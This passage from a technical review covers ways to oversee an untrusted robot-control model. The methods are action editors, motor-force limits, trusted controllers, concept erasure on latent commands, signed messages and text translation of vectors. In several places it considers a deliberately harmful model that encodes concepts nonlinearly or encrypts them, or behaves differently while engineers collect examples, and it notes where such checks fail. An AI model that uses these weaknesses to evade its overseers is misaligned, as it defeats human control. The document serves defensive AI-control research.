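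In simulation, a VLA model steering through a slalom course succeeded 33% of the time alone and 77% with LIFT. Partial diffusion, the one-step copilot and GRIP all stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unassisted rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that a short chunk contains only weak evidence of which route the policy has chosen, and that the added noise easily hides it. The vase example shows the same effect. When the task was placing a can or entering a code on a keypad, GRIP roughly matched or beat LIFT in several comparisons, probably because the direction of a short movement already reveals the target.

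GRIP was the stronger method on a real arm:

| Task | No editor | One-step copilot | GRIP | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 18 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Carrying a cup around an obstacle | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

To test whether GLOVES edits the right chunks, Sun and colleagues also inserted known errors into the output of a nearly perfect policy. GLOVES flagged every chunk with random noise, 93% of slowed-down chunks, 76% of chunks with a constant offset in one control, and 34% of chunks that repeated the previous one. It flagged only 0.3% of unaltered chunks. Many of the repeated chunks may have been harmless, since repeating a movement is often still reasonable half a second later. Editing only the flagged chunks instead of all of them changed average success by less than four points on any task, so selective editing kept nearly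 all of the benefit and sometimes did slightly better.

The detector measures how unusual an action is, not how dangerous it is. If a VLA model finds a better way to hold a cup than any demonstrator did, GLOVES may flag the grip and move it back towards the ordinary one. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the policies were worse at fine control than the experts whose actions GLOVES had learned. The experiments also measured task success rather than harm, so the gains are evidence about usefulness but provide little evidence about safety.

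### Flow Reversal Steering

Adding random noise destroys information, and how much it destroys depends on a setting that is hard to choose. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, found partial noising highly sensitive to this setting and ineffective in their tests. Their method runs the flow backwards from an action to the noise that would produce it:

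*a*(*t* − *h*) = *a*(*t*) − *h* × velocity at *a*(*t*)

where *t* falls from 1 (the action) to 0 (pure noise) in steps of size *h*. The flow then runs forwards again from that noise. With infinitely small steps, this returns exactly the original action. With ten steps in each direction, the small errors at each step leave an action that is similar to the original but closer to what the flow has learned.

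In the scalar example with an ideal flow, ten steps each way turn 3 into 2.3, and a hundred steps each way turn it into 2.9. Unlike partial diffusion, the method adds no randomness, so the same proposal always gives the same result. But the size of the correction depends on numerical error, which is an odd thing to rely on for safety because making the calculation more accurate weakens the editor.

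Tang and colleagues use flow reversal in the opposite direction from trusted editing. A person or a vision-language model gives a rough direction, such as "move right", and a capable robot policy turns it into a precise movement. After less than a minute of training on the results, a small additional policy raised task success by up to 95 percentage points. This division of labour is attractive because a weak but trusted model can choose a direction much more easily than it can control a grip, but it leaves the capable policy to determine the robot's final movement. To use flow reversal as a safeguard, an engineer would have to run the untrusted model's actions through a flow trained only on trusted behaviour.

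### Limits that hold for any sequence of commands

An engineer can avoid learned models altogether by limiting how hard the machine can push. Consider a cart whose speed *x* falls by a tenth in every step through friction, and which a motor pushes with force *u*:

*x*′ = 0.9*x* + *u*

If *u* never exceeds 1 in size and the cart starts at rest, its speed after *k* steps is at most 10(1 − 0.9^*k*). The speed can get close to 10, but no sequence of commands can make it reach 10. The cart's *reachable set* is the set of all speeds that some sequence of commands can produce.

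Now suppose that a speed of 6 is dangerous. With a limit of 0.6 on the motor, the speed after *k* steps is at most 6(1 − 0.9^*k*), which is always below 6. But the cart responds more slowly, taking 18 steps instead of 7 to reach a speed of 5 from rest. A filter that measured the speed would still let the cart reach 5 in 7 steps, because it would cut the force only when the next push would bring the speed to 6. The fixed limit, however, needs no measurement, prediction or computing time while the cart is moving.

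Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, extend this idea to machines with many state variables and several motors. Computing the exact reachable set is impractical for such machines, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *m*

where *m* is the number of controls and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. Engineers describe the dangerous states as everything beyond one or more flat boundaries. An optimisation program then looks for the largest limits on the controls whose ellipsoid touches a boundary without crossing it. For the cart, the ellipsoid is just the interval from −6 to 6, and the answer is a limit of 0.6. For more complicated machines, the ellipsoid includes some states that the machine can't actually reach, so the limits may be tighter than necessary.

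Each additional danger can make the limits much tighter. In an example with two motors, the original limits were 2.83 and 3.16. Avoiding one dangerous region reduced them to 2.75 and 2.27, and avoiding a second as well reduced them to 1.33 and 0.87. A household robot with a long list of dangers might have very little freedom left.

Kafash and colleagues also simulated three vehicles driving one metre apart at 60 kilometres per hour. Each vehicle had a basic controller that watched its neighbours by radar, and an additional controller that used wireless messages, which an attacker could falsify. When the wireless controller could change a vehicle's acceleration by about 1 metre per second squared, false data could cause a collision. With the calculated limits, which were between 0.17 and 0.22, the same attack caused no collision, but the vehicles took longer to reach their intended speed and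 spacing.

This arrangement suits trusted editing because a simple, trusted controller keeps the vehicles apart and the untrusted one can make only small adjustments. The limits apply whether the bad command comes from a false sensor reading, an intercepted message or malicious software, because they act on whatever command reaches the motor.

Limits work only on machines that settle when left alone. If the cart had no friction, the equation would be *x*′ = *x* + *u*, and even a limit of 0.01 would let the speed reach 6 after 600 steps. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set of an unstable machine has no bound. A standing humanoid is unstable because any small lean grows into a fall. Limiting its motors would also take away the strength it needs to catch itself.

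### Keeping part of the motor's range for a trusted controller

A trusted controller that counteracts an attacker's commands can relax the limits on a stable machine and may make it possible to defend an unstable one. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2019) gives an attacker a share *α* of each actuator's range and a defender the rest. It calculates a share above which no defence can keep the machine within its permitted states indefinitely.

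The answer depends on *ρ*, the factor by which the fastest-growing deviation multiplies in each step when nobody intervenes. For a machine with *ρ* of 1 or more, the critical share is

1 ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 1.1, this is about 48%, and if it is 1.5, it is 40%. For any unstable machine, the defender must therefore control more than half of the range. For a stable machine, the critical share is

(1 + *H*(1 − *ρ*)) ÷ 2

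where *H* compares the permitted range of states with the full range of the actuators. For the cart, *H* is 6, so the critical share is 80%. An untrusted model could thus control 0.8 of the motor's force if a trusted controller could use the other 0.2 to slow the cart down. Without that help, its limit was 0.6. Using only its own share, it would reach a speed of 5 in 10 steps instead of 18.

This is less simple than a fixed limit because the trusted controller has to measure the speed. The formulas also apply only to certain linear systems, and in general they show when defence is impossible, not when it will succeed. In the examples Trodden and colleagues computed, the true critical share was sometimes lower than the formula suggested. An engineer should therefore treat these figures as upper limits on an untrusted model's share.

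### Guarantees against a deliberately harmful controller

Suppose the untrusted model outputs a force of 1 at every step to make the cart go too fast. Partial diffusion that preserves half the variance reduces this to 0.5 on average. If trusted actions follow a standard normal distribution at every speed, the cart settles at an average speed of 5. But the copilot also adds randomness, and over a long run the speed is above 6 about 31% of the time. A copilot whose demonstrators slowed down at high speed would do better, so the result depends heavily on the recordings. With a fixed limit of 0.6 on the force, the speed never reaches 6, whatever the model outputs.

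The mathematical guarantee for partial diffusion covers only the distance between a proposal and its edited version. It doesn't limit the harm from a single edited action or cover the combined effect of many small changes. GLOVES supports its detector with good measurements, but they come from four kinds of artificial error in a policy that had no reason to avoid detection. Neither method gives a defender a worst case to plan for when the harm is deliberate.

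A fixed limit guarantees safety under the same conditions as the Simplex proofs: the machine starts in a safe state, the list of dangerous states is complete, the model of the machine is accurate, and there is no tampering. To rule out tampering, the limit should sit between the controller and the motor, or be a physical property of the motor.

A speed limit can reduce some harms that nobody has listed. A two-kilogram gripper moving at 1 metre per second carries one joule of kinetic energy, and at half that speed it carries a quarter as much, so a slower robot does less damage in almost any collision. But a slow robot can still empty a kettle over someone. A copilot trained on demonstrations might prevent this if it can tell a full kettle from an empty one, because few demonstrators will have emptied a full kettle over a person.

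Engineers can combine the two methods and apply the limit last. The copilot can then correct clumsy or unusual movements, and its mistakes can't break the guarantee because the limit also applies to its commands.

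## Removing part of a latent command

A limit on the motors acts after the robot's networks have turned a command into numbers for every joint. An editor could act earlier, on the latent command that a slow network sends to a fast one. If the slow network produces eight vectors a second and the fast one produces 200 sets of joint targets, each vector shapes 25 sets, so one good edit could replace 25 small corrections. The editor would also have an eighth of a second to make that edit, instead of five milliseconds. However, it is difficult to find something in the vector to remove.

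### Why there is no obvious part to cut

Joint training need not give any single number in a latent command its own meaning, so two robots can encode the same command differently. Suppose a receiving network computes the speed of a reach from two numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In one robot, the weights are (1, 0), and the command for a speed of 5 is (5, 0). In another, the weights are (0.6, 0.8), and the command is (3, 4), because 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Both robots move identically, and training could have produced either. But an editor that sets the second number to zero changes nothing in the first robot and slows the second to 1.8. In a vector with hundreds of numbers, one meaning can be spread over all of them, and each number can contribute to many meanings.

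The meaning of a vector also depends on which network receives it. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text can share them directly with copies of the same model, but different models generally need a learned translation. An editor also can't look up a word and delete it. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that each input token has an identity in the model's vocabulary, while a step of latent reasoning exists only as a continuous vector.

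### LEACE, the smallest linear edit

The closest thing to an edit is *concept erasure*, which removes information about one chosen concept from a set of vectors and is designed to keep everything else. It can be used for fairness, for example to stop a program that screens job applications from using applicants' gender. The method looks for directions, which can combine all the coordinates, so it can work even if no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. For a robot, the concept might be "this command leads to a collision".

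Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved the problem for linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Let *X* be the vector and *Z* its label, such as harmful or safe. *X* *linearly guards* *Z* if no linear classifier can predict *Z* from *X* better than a classifier that ignores *X* and always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss function, a class that includes the usual ways of scoring errors in training. Belrose and colleagues proved that *X* linearly guards *Z* exactly when every label has the same average vector:

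mean of *X* among vectors with label *i* = mean of all *X*, for every *i*

One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, the average loss over a group of vectors is never lower than the loss at the group's mean. If harmful and safe commands have the same mean, a linear classifier therefore can't do better than if every command were that mean vector, in which case it couldn't tell harmful commands from safe ones.

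The smallest edit that achieves this is

edited *x* = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the overall mean. *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula isolates what a linear classifier could use and subtracts it. Belrose and colleagues proved that, among edits that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant, none achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change. With only two labels, the formula removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Once engineers have fitted it, it takes a single matrix multiplication per command.

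Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on text rather than robots. They erased information about gender from vectors that the language model BERT had produced from short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters did far more damage, raising its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. The damage from erasing a concept therefore depends on how much the receiving network relies on that concept.

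LEACE also edits every vector, including the safe ones. Suppose safe commands average −1 along the harmful direction, harmful ones average +1, and the examples contain equal numbers of each. LEACE then moves every command to 0 along that direction, which shifts the safe commands toward the harmful side. An engineer could add a constant to move them all to −1. The guarantee would still hold, but the change would no longer be the smallest possible.

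### When harmful and useful meanings overlap

Suppose the first number in a command sets the speed of a reach and the second sets the strength of the grip, with 0 as the average for both. Harmful commands tend to be both fast and hard, and they differ from safe ones along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The editor receives (5, 0), a fast reach with an average grip. If the two numbers vary equally and independently, LEACE measures how far the command points in the harmful direction and subtracts that part:

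5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The reach loses 36% of its speed because harmful commands differ from others partly in speed. The grip also becomes much looser than average, although the original grip was fine, so the robot may drop what it is holding.

LEACE does less damage when the useful number varies more. If speed has twice the standard deviation of grip, a speed of 5 is less unusual, and the edited command is about (4.4, −0.8). Older methods that always subtract at right angles still return (3.2, −2.4).

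Another way to limit the damage is to protect the useful content explicitly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that keeps linear guardedness and preserves the covariance between the vectors and a task label. If that label is speed, and the two numbers again vary equally, the method leaves (5, 0) unchanged. But it turns (0, 5), a hard grip at average speed, into (−3.75, 0), a slow reach with an average grip. With only two numbers, protecting speed removes all control over the grip. A longer vector has more directions, so the loss may be smaller.

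### Harm that no single direction reveals

Now suppose the robot is carrying a tray. The first number raises the left hand (+1) or lowers it (−1), and the second does the same for the right hand. The tray stays level after (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and tips after (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

If all four commands are equally common, the level pair and the tipping pair each average to (0, 0). The vectors already guard the label linearly, so LEACE removes nothing. But the receiving network can easily distinguish level commands from tipping ones by subtracting one number from the other and ignoring the sign, which gives 0 for a level tray and 2 for a tipping one.

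*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a weighted sum may still rank cases correctly even when safe and harmful commands have equal averages. Suppose safe commands always score 0, while harmful ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, yet a random harmful command scores higher than a random safe one 90% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues argue that linear methods may still be enough for neural networks, because other research suggests that networks often store features as directions. That may be true of a concept such as gender, but physical harm often depends on how two things relate, such as the relative heights of two hands holding a tray. If the receiving network controls each hand separately, the sending network need not store "the tray will tip" as its own direction.

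### Nonlinear erasure and what it costs

Nonlinear methods try to produce vectors from which no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, reaches zero only when the vector and the concept are independent. No formula gives the best edit, so their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

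1. It trains a small network to reduce the dependence on the unwanted concept while preserving the dependence on the original vector, and on the useful task if labels for it exist.
2. It selects functions of the result that carry the most useful information without correlating with the unwanted concept, and starts the next round from those.

In one experiment, the vectors came from tweets. The useful content was whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the unwanted concept was the author's race, which the dataset equates with dialect. The researchers varied how closely the two were linked. At 80%, for example, four fifths of the happy tweets and one fifth of the sad ones were in African-American English. They then erased until the best of several classifiers identified race only 55% of the time:

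| Link between race and mood | Mood accuracy before | Mood accuracy after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 99% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 92% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 85% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 80% |

The last column understates the loss, because guessing would get about half the tweets right. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different method. Useful content independent of the erased concept survived almost intact, and content linked to it deteriorated steadily as the link grew stronger.

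Two of Akbari and colleagues' findings are encouraging for an editor. First, in other experiments Obliviator kept more useful content when it had labels for the task, whereas it had no mood labels in this one. Second, it worked better on vectors from more capable models. With vectors from a DeepSeek model and profession labels, it erased gender from biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a model has learned to represent the world, so a stronger untrusted model might be easier to edit than a weaker one.

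However, they attribute the worsening results in the table to the skewed sample, which misrepresents the true link between concept and content. Robot engineers would probably have a skewed sample too, because harmful commands are rare and engineers would have to stage them in a few situations.

Obliviator also outputs vectors in a new format, so a robot's receiving network would need retraining before it could use them, whereas LEACE keeps the original coordinates. Akbari and colleagues measured usefulness with classifiers trained on the new vectors. Testing whether the concept has been removed is also difficult. After a simplified, one-step version of the method, neural-network classifiers recovered the concept no better than chance, but a different type of classifier still reached about 80% accuracy.

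### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Some loss is unavoidable even with an ideal method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound. Let *A* be the concept, *X* the original vector and *Z* the edited one. If *Z* reveals nothing about *A*, then

information that *Z* keeps about *X* ≤ *H*(*X* | *A*)

where *H*(*X* | *A*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who already knows *A*. Suppose a robot has four equally likely commands: reach left gently, reach right gently, reach left roughly and reach right roughly. Identifying one of them takes two bits. Someone who already knows whether the command is gentle or rough needs only one more bit, so perfect erasure of roughness can keep at most one. It reaches that limit by merging the four commands into "left" and "right".

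The method in the paper reaches the bound when both groups contain the same number of commands with the same probabilities. If gentle commands go left 90% of the time and rough ones only 50%, the word "left" is a hint that the command is gentle. Perfect erasure then has to change some directions. It could leave the gentle commands alone and switch 80% of the rough rightward reaches to leftward, so that both groups go left 90% of the time.

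This requires knowing which group each command belongs to, and the theory assumes that no vector occurs in both groups. An editor that could recognise rough commands so reliably would have little reason to erase anything, because it could replace them and pass the gentle ones unchanged. Erasure is therefore most attractive when the dangerous direction is known but the editor can't confidently classify individual commands.

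### Labelled examples and a sender that keeps its code

All these methods learn from labelled examples. People can't label a latent command by reading it, as they can a biography. Engineers could run the receiving network in a simulator and label each vector by what the robot does. But the outcome also depends on the scene, which an eraser that receives only the vector can't take into account. Engineers could also give the eraser a description of the scene, but they would then need examples of many combinations of command and scene. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit their edits for parts of speech. A program labelled those tokens automatically, but simulating four million collisions would take much more work.

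Erasure also assumes that the sender keeps encoding the concept as it did in the examples. Ordinary training could break this assumption without bad intent. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained with erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They also conjecture that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every possible reader without damaging the rest of the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted.

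The robot can act only on a code that the receiving network can decode, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. If engineers stop training this network, the sender can't develop a new code with it. But the network may already be able to decode many versions of the same order, and the examples may cover only some of them. A sensible precaution is to freeze both networks before collecting examples, and to collect new ones after every update. This protects against gradual drift, but not against a sender that behaves differently while engineers collect the examples.

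### Shared memory between language models

Teams of language models provide better measurements of how useful latent messages are. As a language model reads, its attention layers compute vectors called keys and values for each token, and the model stores them for reuse. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this store the *KV cache*. One model can pass its cache to another instead of writing a message.

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, split the evidence for each question among several specialists, all running the same model. In one version, the specialists sent short text statements to a coordinator, which answered the question. In the other, they sent their complete KV caches. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

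| Questions | Model | Text messages | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (65) | Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 41.5% |
| HotPotQA (7,405) | Qwen3-4B | 24.4% | 45.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 52.8% |

The first row is statistically weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +23.1 percentage points. The gains on HotPotQA were measured on far more questions. An editor that required text would have kept 54% to 72% of the correct answers. The text messages were short, so better ones might narrow the gap. On HiddenBench, the smaller model answered only 27.7% of questions correctly when it had all the evidence in one prompt, so access to the evidence can't fully explain the advantage of shared memory. Sharing memory also required sending an average of 279 megabytes per question on HiddenBench.

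Editing a latent command is hard. *LCGuard* (2026) describes a system that transforms a KV cache before passing it on, but it does this to protect private information, not to remove harmful instructions. In Brito and Baquero's most demanding test, a learned sanitiser did no better than discarding messages at random.

Discarding a message lowers accuracy only slightly when the editor knows which one to discard and the others contain enough evidence. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the coordinator got 47.0% right with every specialist's memory, 45.0% after dropping one memory, and 46.0% after replacing that memory with the specialist's text statement. On HiddenBench, dropping one memory left the score at 33.8%, but replacing it with the text statement reduced the score to 18.5%. A robot with a single slow network has no other specialists to rely on, so discarding its latent command leaves it without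 a new instruction.

### Why an unaltered message can still be harmful

Brito and Baquero had more success with the narrower problem of detecting changes to a message on its way to the coordinator. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, its own identity and the current session. The coordinator's side recomputes the code and rejects the message if the codes differ. In a replay of recorded messages, the check accepted all 774 genuine ones and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used stored descriptions instead of the full caches, but in separate tests the check also caught a change to a single number. *KVMARK* (2026) addresses the same problem with a watermark.

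A valid code shows who sent the message and that it arrived unchanged, but not that its contents are safe. If an untrusted model sends a command to tip a pan of hot oil over someone, the code will be valid because the command is what the model sent. Brito and Baquero therefore exclude senders that sign their own harmful messages from the threats the check can protect against.

The same check can still protect an edited command. Editing changes the message, so the sender's code no longer matches, and a receiver that relied on that code would reject every edited command. The editor therefore needs its own key, and the receiving network should get only commands that carry the editor's code. As long as the untrusted model can't obtain that key, it can't bypass the editor or restore what the editor removed.

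## Putting words in place of latent commands

Concept erasure tries to remove part of an unreadable vector. Engineers could instead turn the command into text that an editor can read and change. In a *language-only* design, the robot's planner sends the controller only written commands. In a *translation* design, the planner sends a vector, one network turns it into text, the editor changes the text, and another network turns the result back into a vector. A *motion-only* design instead passes the vector to the controller unread, and the editor changes only the resulting movement.

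Both designs that use words lose detail. "Put the cup on the table" omits the speed, the grip and the path. If those details were in the planner's vector, removing the vector may make the robot do the task badly. If they still reach the motors by another route, the editor hasn't checked them.

### Written commands in six styles

VLA models usually learn from short labels for whole tasks, which give an editor little to work with. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained a model to accept more detailed commands. They used other AI models to relabel an existing collection of robot recordings, which turned 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands in six styles:

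- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- single motions, such as "move left" or "open gripper"
- paths for the gripper, written as points in the camera image
- positions of objects, also written as points in the image
- combinations of these

To test how well the robot could perform with good commands, the researchers let a person rewrite its commands while it worked. The person had to wait at least two seconds between changes, so they couldn't steer every movement. With all the styles available, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. With any single detailed style, it still did better than with whole-task labels, but no style was best for every kind of task. Pointing worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the robot could pick up something whose name it didn't know. Commands for single motions worked best for tasks that involved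 spatial relations.

A vision-language model, Gemini 3.0, then took the person's place on longer tasks and wrote a new command every 20 steps. In one run, the robot confused a mushroom with a hammer. A model limited to subtasks can only repeat "reach for the hammer", which leads to the same mistake. With every style of command available, Gemini told the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle. Gemini consistently did better with every style than when limited to subtasks.

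This is encouraging for trusted editing, because neither the person nor Gemini had to know how to control an arm. However, both were trying to complete the task, and Chen and colleagues measured success rather than harm. A safety edit may also need the robot to follow a command literally, which this robot doesn't always do. When told to "move left", it tends to move left towards an object. This helps it pick things up, but an editor that tells it to move its hand left, away from a child, may send the hand into a glass.

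### Commands that the robot ignores or can't carry out

The effect of editing a robot command depends on what the controller has learned, which is not true of editing a line of code. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) gives two reasons why language may fail to produce the desired behaviour. The VLA model may ignore the words, or it may lack the skill, for example when someone asks a pick-and-place robot to pour from a cup. The first problem is more serious for an editor, because the robot may still do what the editor removed from the command.

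Small changes in wording can also have large effects. On a real arm, the VLA model π0.5 sorted two cubes into two baskets in 56.7% of trials when the instruction named the colour of each basket, but in 6.7% when it only asked for baskets of a similar colour to the cubes. The second instruction is vaguer, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an editor that rewrites a sentence to remove one danger could easily spoil the rest of the task.

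Jeong and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to write commands that π0.5 responds to. A program narrates videos of the robot at work, and a language model writes 16 variants of each narration. The robot tries the variants, and the small model learns from those that raise the success rate most. Using the small model's commands, the robot sorted the cubes in 93.3% of trials that began with the original instruction and 60.0% of those that began with the vaguer one. The method could not supply missing skills. On seven of 13 new combinations of familiar actions, the robot never succeeded under any method compared.

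The new commands sometimes lowered task success, which Jeong and colleagues call a harmful intervention. They trained another component to predict from the first camera images how much the new commands would help. If the prediction is below a threshold, the robot keeps the original instruction.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected *m* cases in which new commands had been harmful and ranked them by predicted benefit, from lowest to highest. For an accepted error rate of *α*, the threshold is the prediction at position

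*k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 18. If a new harmful case resembles the collected ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the enlarged ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of landing above the threshold.

In simulation, this calibration cut the share of harmful interventions that went ahead from 38.9% to 9.3%. On the real arm, it fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. One task was to put a bowl on a microwave and close its door. With a reworded instruction, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time without help, 46.7% with new commands, and 70.0% with new commands and the calibrated threshold.

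An editor could use the same procedure to avoid edits that spoil good work, but the guarantee covers only that error. In simulation, the calibrated system withheld new commands in 32% of the cases where they would have helped, which for a safety editor would be missed dangers. Writing the commands also slowed the robot from 14.7 new decisions a second to 3.6.

### Vectors and words with the same controller

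In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared latent and language commands by giving both to the same controller. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift one of two identical cubes. The latent command was a vector, called a *plan latent*, that gave the position of the chosen cube. The researchers compared it with three forms of language command. In the first, a separate reasoning model chose the cube and passed its decision to the controller. In the second, the controller read the written instruction itself. In the third, a trained layer converted the sentence into the same format as the plan latent.

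The table shows how much difference opposite commands made to which cube the robot lifted, with 95% intervals in brackets. Zero means the command had no influence.

| Command | Training run 1 | Training run 2 | Training run 3 | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan latent | 0.70 (0.47 to 0.90) | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.73) | 0.45 (0.18 to 0.75) | 33% |
| Reasoning model | −0.05 (−0.30 to 0.13) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.15) | 50% |
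| Written instruction | 0.13 (−0.05 to 0.35) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.45) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.43) | 13% |
| Converted sentence | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 6% |

The robot grasped cubes more often with the reasoning model's commands than with the plan latent, so poor grasping can't explain why it didn't follow those commands. It hardly ever grasped anything with the converted sentence, so we can learn little about language from that row.

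The evidence is weak because there were only three training runs, and the intervals reflect variation across eight room layouts, although the paper's main text counts 40 configurations. The result also conflicts with the near-perfect control that Chen and colleagues achieved with words. Their model had learned from nearly two million commands, whereas this controller learned a single task, so the difference in results probably comes from the training rather than from language itself.

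In the same experiment, when the plan latent specified one cube and the language command specified the other, the robot lifted the plan latent's cube in all 240 trials. Changing a written command may therefore have no effect if the robot also receives a latent. An engineer who adds a written command for the editor to check also has to remove the latent.

However, a command can be readable without being in words. An editor can compare a position with a map of the room without knowing why the planner chose it. Cercola and colleagues also trained a network to compress recorded movements into two numbers with no assigned meaning. The robot followed these about as well as the readable position, with a difference of 0.03, so making the command readable didn't measurably reduce performance on this task. But the task was a choice between two cubes, which takes a single bit of information, and most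 physical tasks need far more.

### Readable targets for a humanoid

Lin, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, studied harder tasks, in which a simulated humanoid had to pick up boxes, open doors and grasp objects. Their planner sends vectors to a controller that they trained earlier and left unchanged. Unlike a list of target poses, each vector selects a way of responding to the robot's state, so the same vector can produce different actions when a door sticks and when it swings freely.

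The planner that sent vectors succeeded in 42.0% of trials on average, compared with 3.5% for one that sent target motions. The second planner never picked up a box or opened a door. If readable commands normally reduced success this much, an editor that required them would cut the robot's success rate by more than nine tenths.

But Lin and colleagues' comparison includes better results for explicit targets. It covers two other systems, LessMimic and OmniContact, which they group with methods that describe an interaction through variables chosen in advance, such as contacts or distances. LessMimic picked up the box in 38.3% of trials, close to the vector planner's 42.1%. OmniContact picked it up in only 29.9%. When the robot started near the box, OmniContact did better than the vector planner, with 49.6% against 44.1%, though it had exact object positions from the simulator. A readable target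 can work well if someone designs it for the task, but it is hard to find one that also works for doors, laundry and stairs.

### Translating a vector into text and back

Translation might avoid that design work, because the planner and controller could keep the vectors they already use. Researchers have built such translators for language models, where they are called *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs). As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, an NLA has two networks. The *verbaliser* turns a vector *z* into a free-form description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description into a new vector *ẑ*. Training rewards the pair for keeping this error small:

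error = 2(1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

The cosine is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect reconstruction has an error of 0. In the same paper, NLAs trained to translate a language model still worked almost as well after that model was lightly retrained, so an engineer might not need a new translator after every small update.

The descriptions can contain a surprising amount of information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a language model, Qwen3-8B, had to identify details such as a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of the internal vectors it produced while reading the text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

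Even an informative description can be *plausible*, meaning that it fits the situation, without being *complete*, meaning that it includes everything in the vector that affects behaviour. NLA training favours plausibility at first. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both networks start by learning from summaries that the language model Claude wrote of the preceding text. A robot's verbaliser with similar training might learn to describe what usually happens next. If the robot is holding a cup above a table, "put the cup on the table" will sound right whether the vector leads the robot to place the cup gently or smash it.

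A *round-trip test* can reveal what is missing. Engineers translate a vector into text and back without editing the text, then run the controller in a simulator from the same starting state, once with the original vector *z* and once with the reconstructed vector *ẑ*. If the robot behaves differently, the translation has lost something that matters. They need to repeat the test from many starting states, because two vectors that produce the same push on a free door may produce different pushes on a stuck one.

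The error used in training can't replace this test. It measures the difference between two vectors, and a small difference can still change what the robot does. Suppose the sign of a command's second number decides whether an arm passes to the left or right of a person. If *z* is (0.995, 0.1) and *ẑ* is (0.995, −0.1), the cosine is 0.98 and the error is only 0.04, but the arm passes the person on the wrong side.

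A successful round trip doesn't prove that the editor has read the whole command. The reconstructor is a trained network too, and it may respond to details of wording that mean nothing to the editor. Engineers should also test edits, for example by changing "quickly" to "slowly" and checking that the robot slows down but otherwise behaves the same.

### What to do with the remainder

If the description is incomplete, *z* and *ẑ* differ by a remainder that the words don't capture. Let *v* be the original description, *v*′ the edited one, and *r*(·) the vector that the reconstructor produces from a description. The engineer can drop the remainder or add it back:

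command without the remainder = *r*(*v*′)

command with the remainder = *r*(*v*′) + (*z* − *r*(*v*))

Suppose a vector sets a speed of 5 and a force of 4, and the description mentions only the speed. The reconstructor fills in an average force of 2, so *r*(*v*) is (5, 2). The editor changes "fast" to "slow", which gives (1, 2). Without the remainder, the robot may be too weak to open a stiff door. With the remainder, the robot gets (1, 4) and can open the door, but it would also apply that force to a hand caught in the way, and the editor never saw the force setting.

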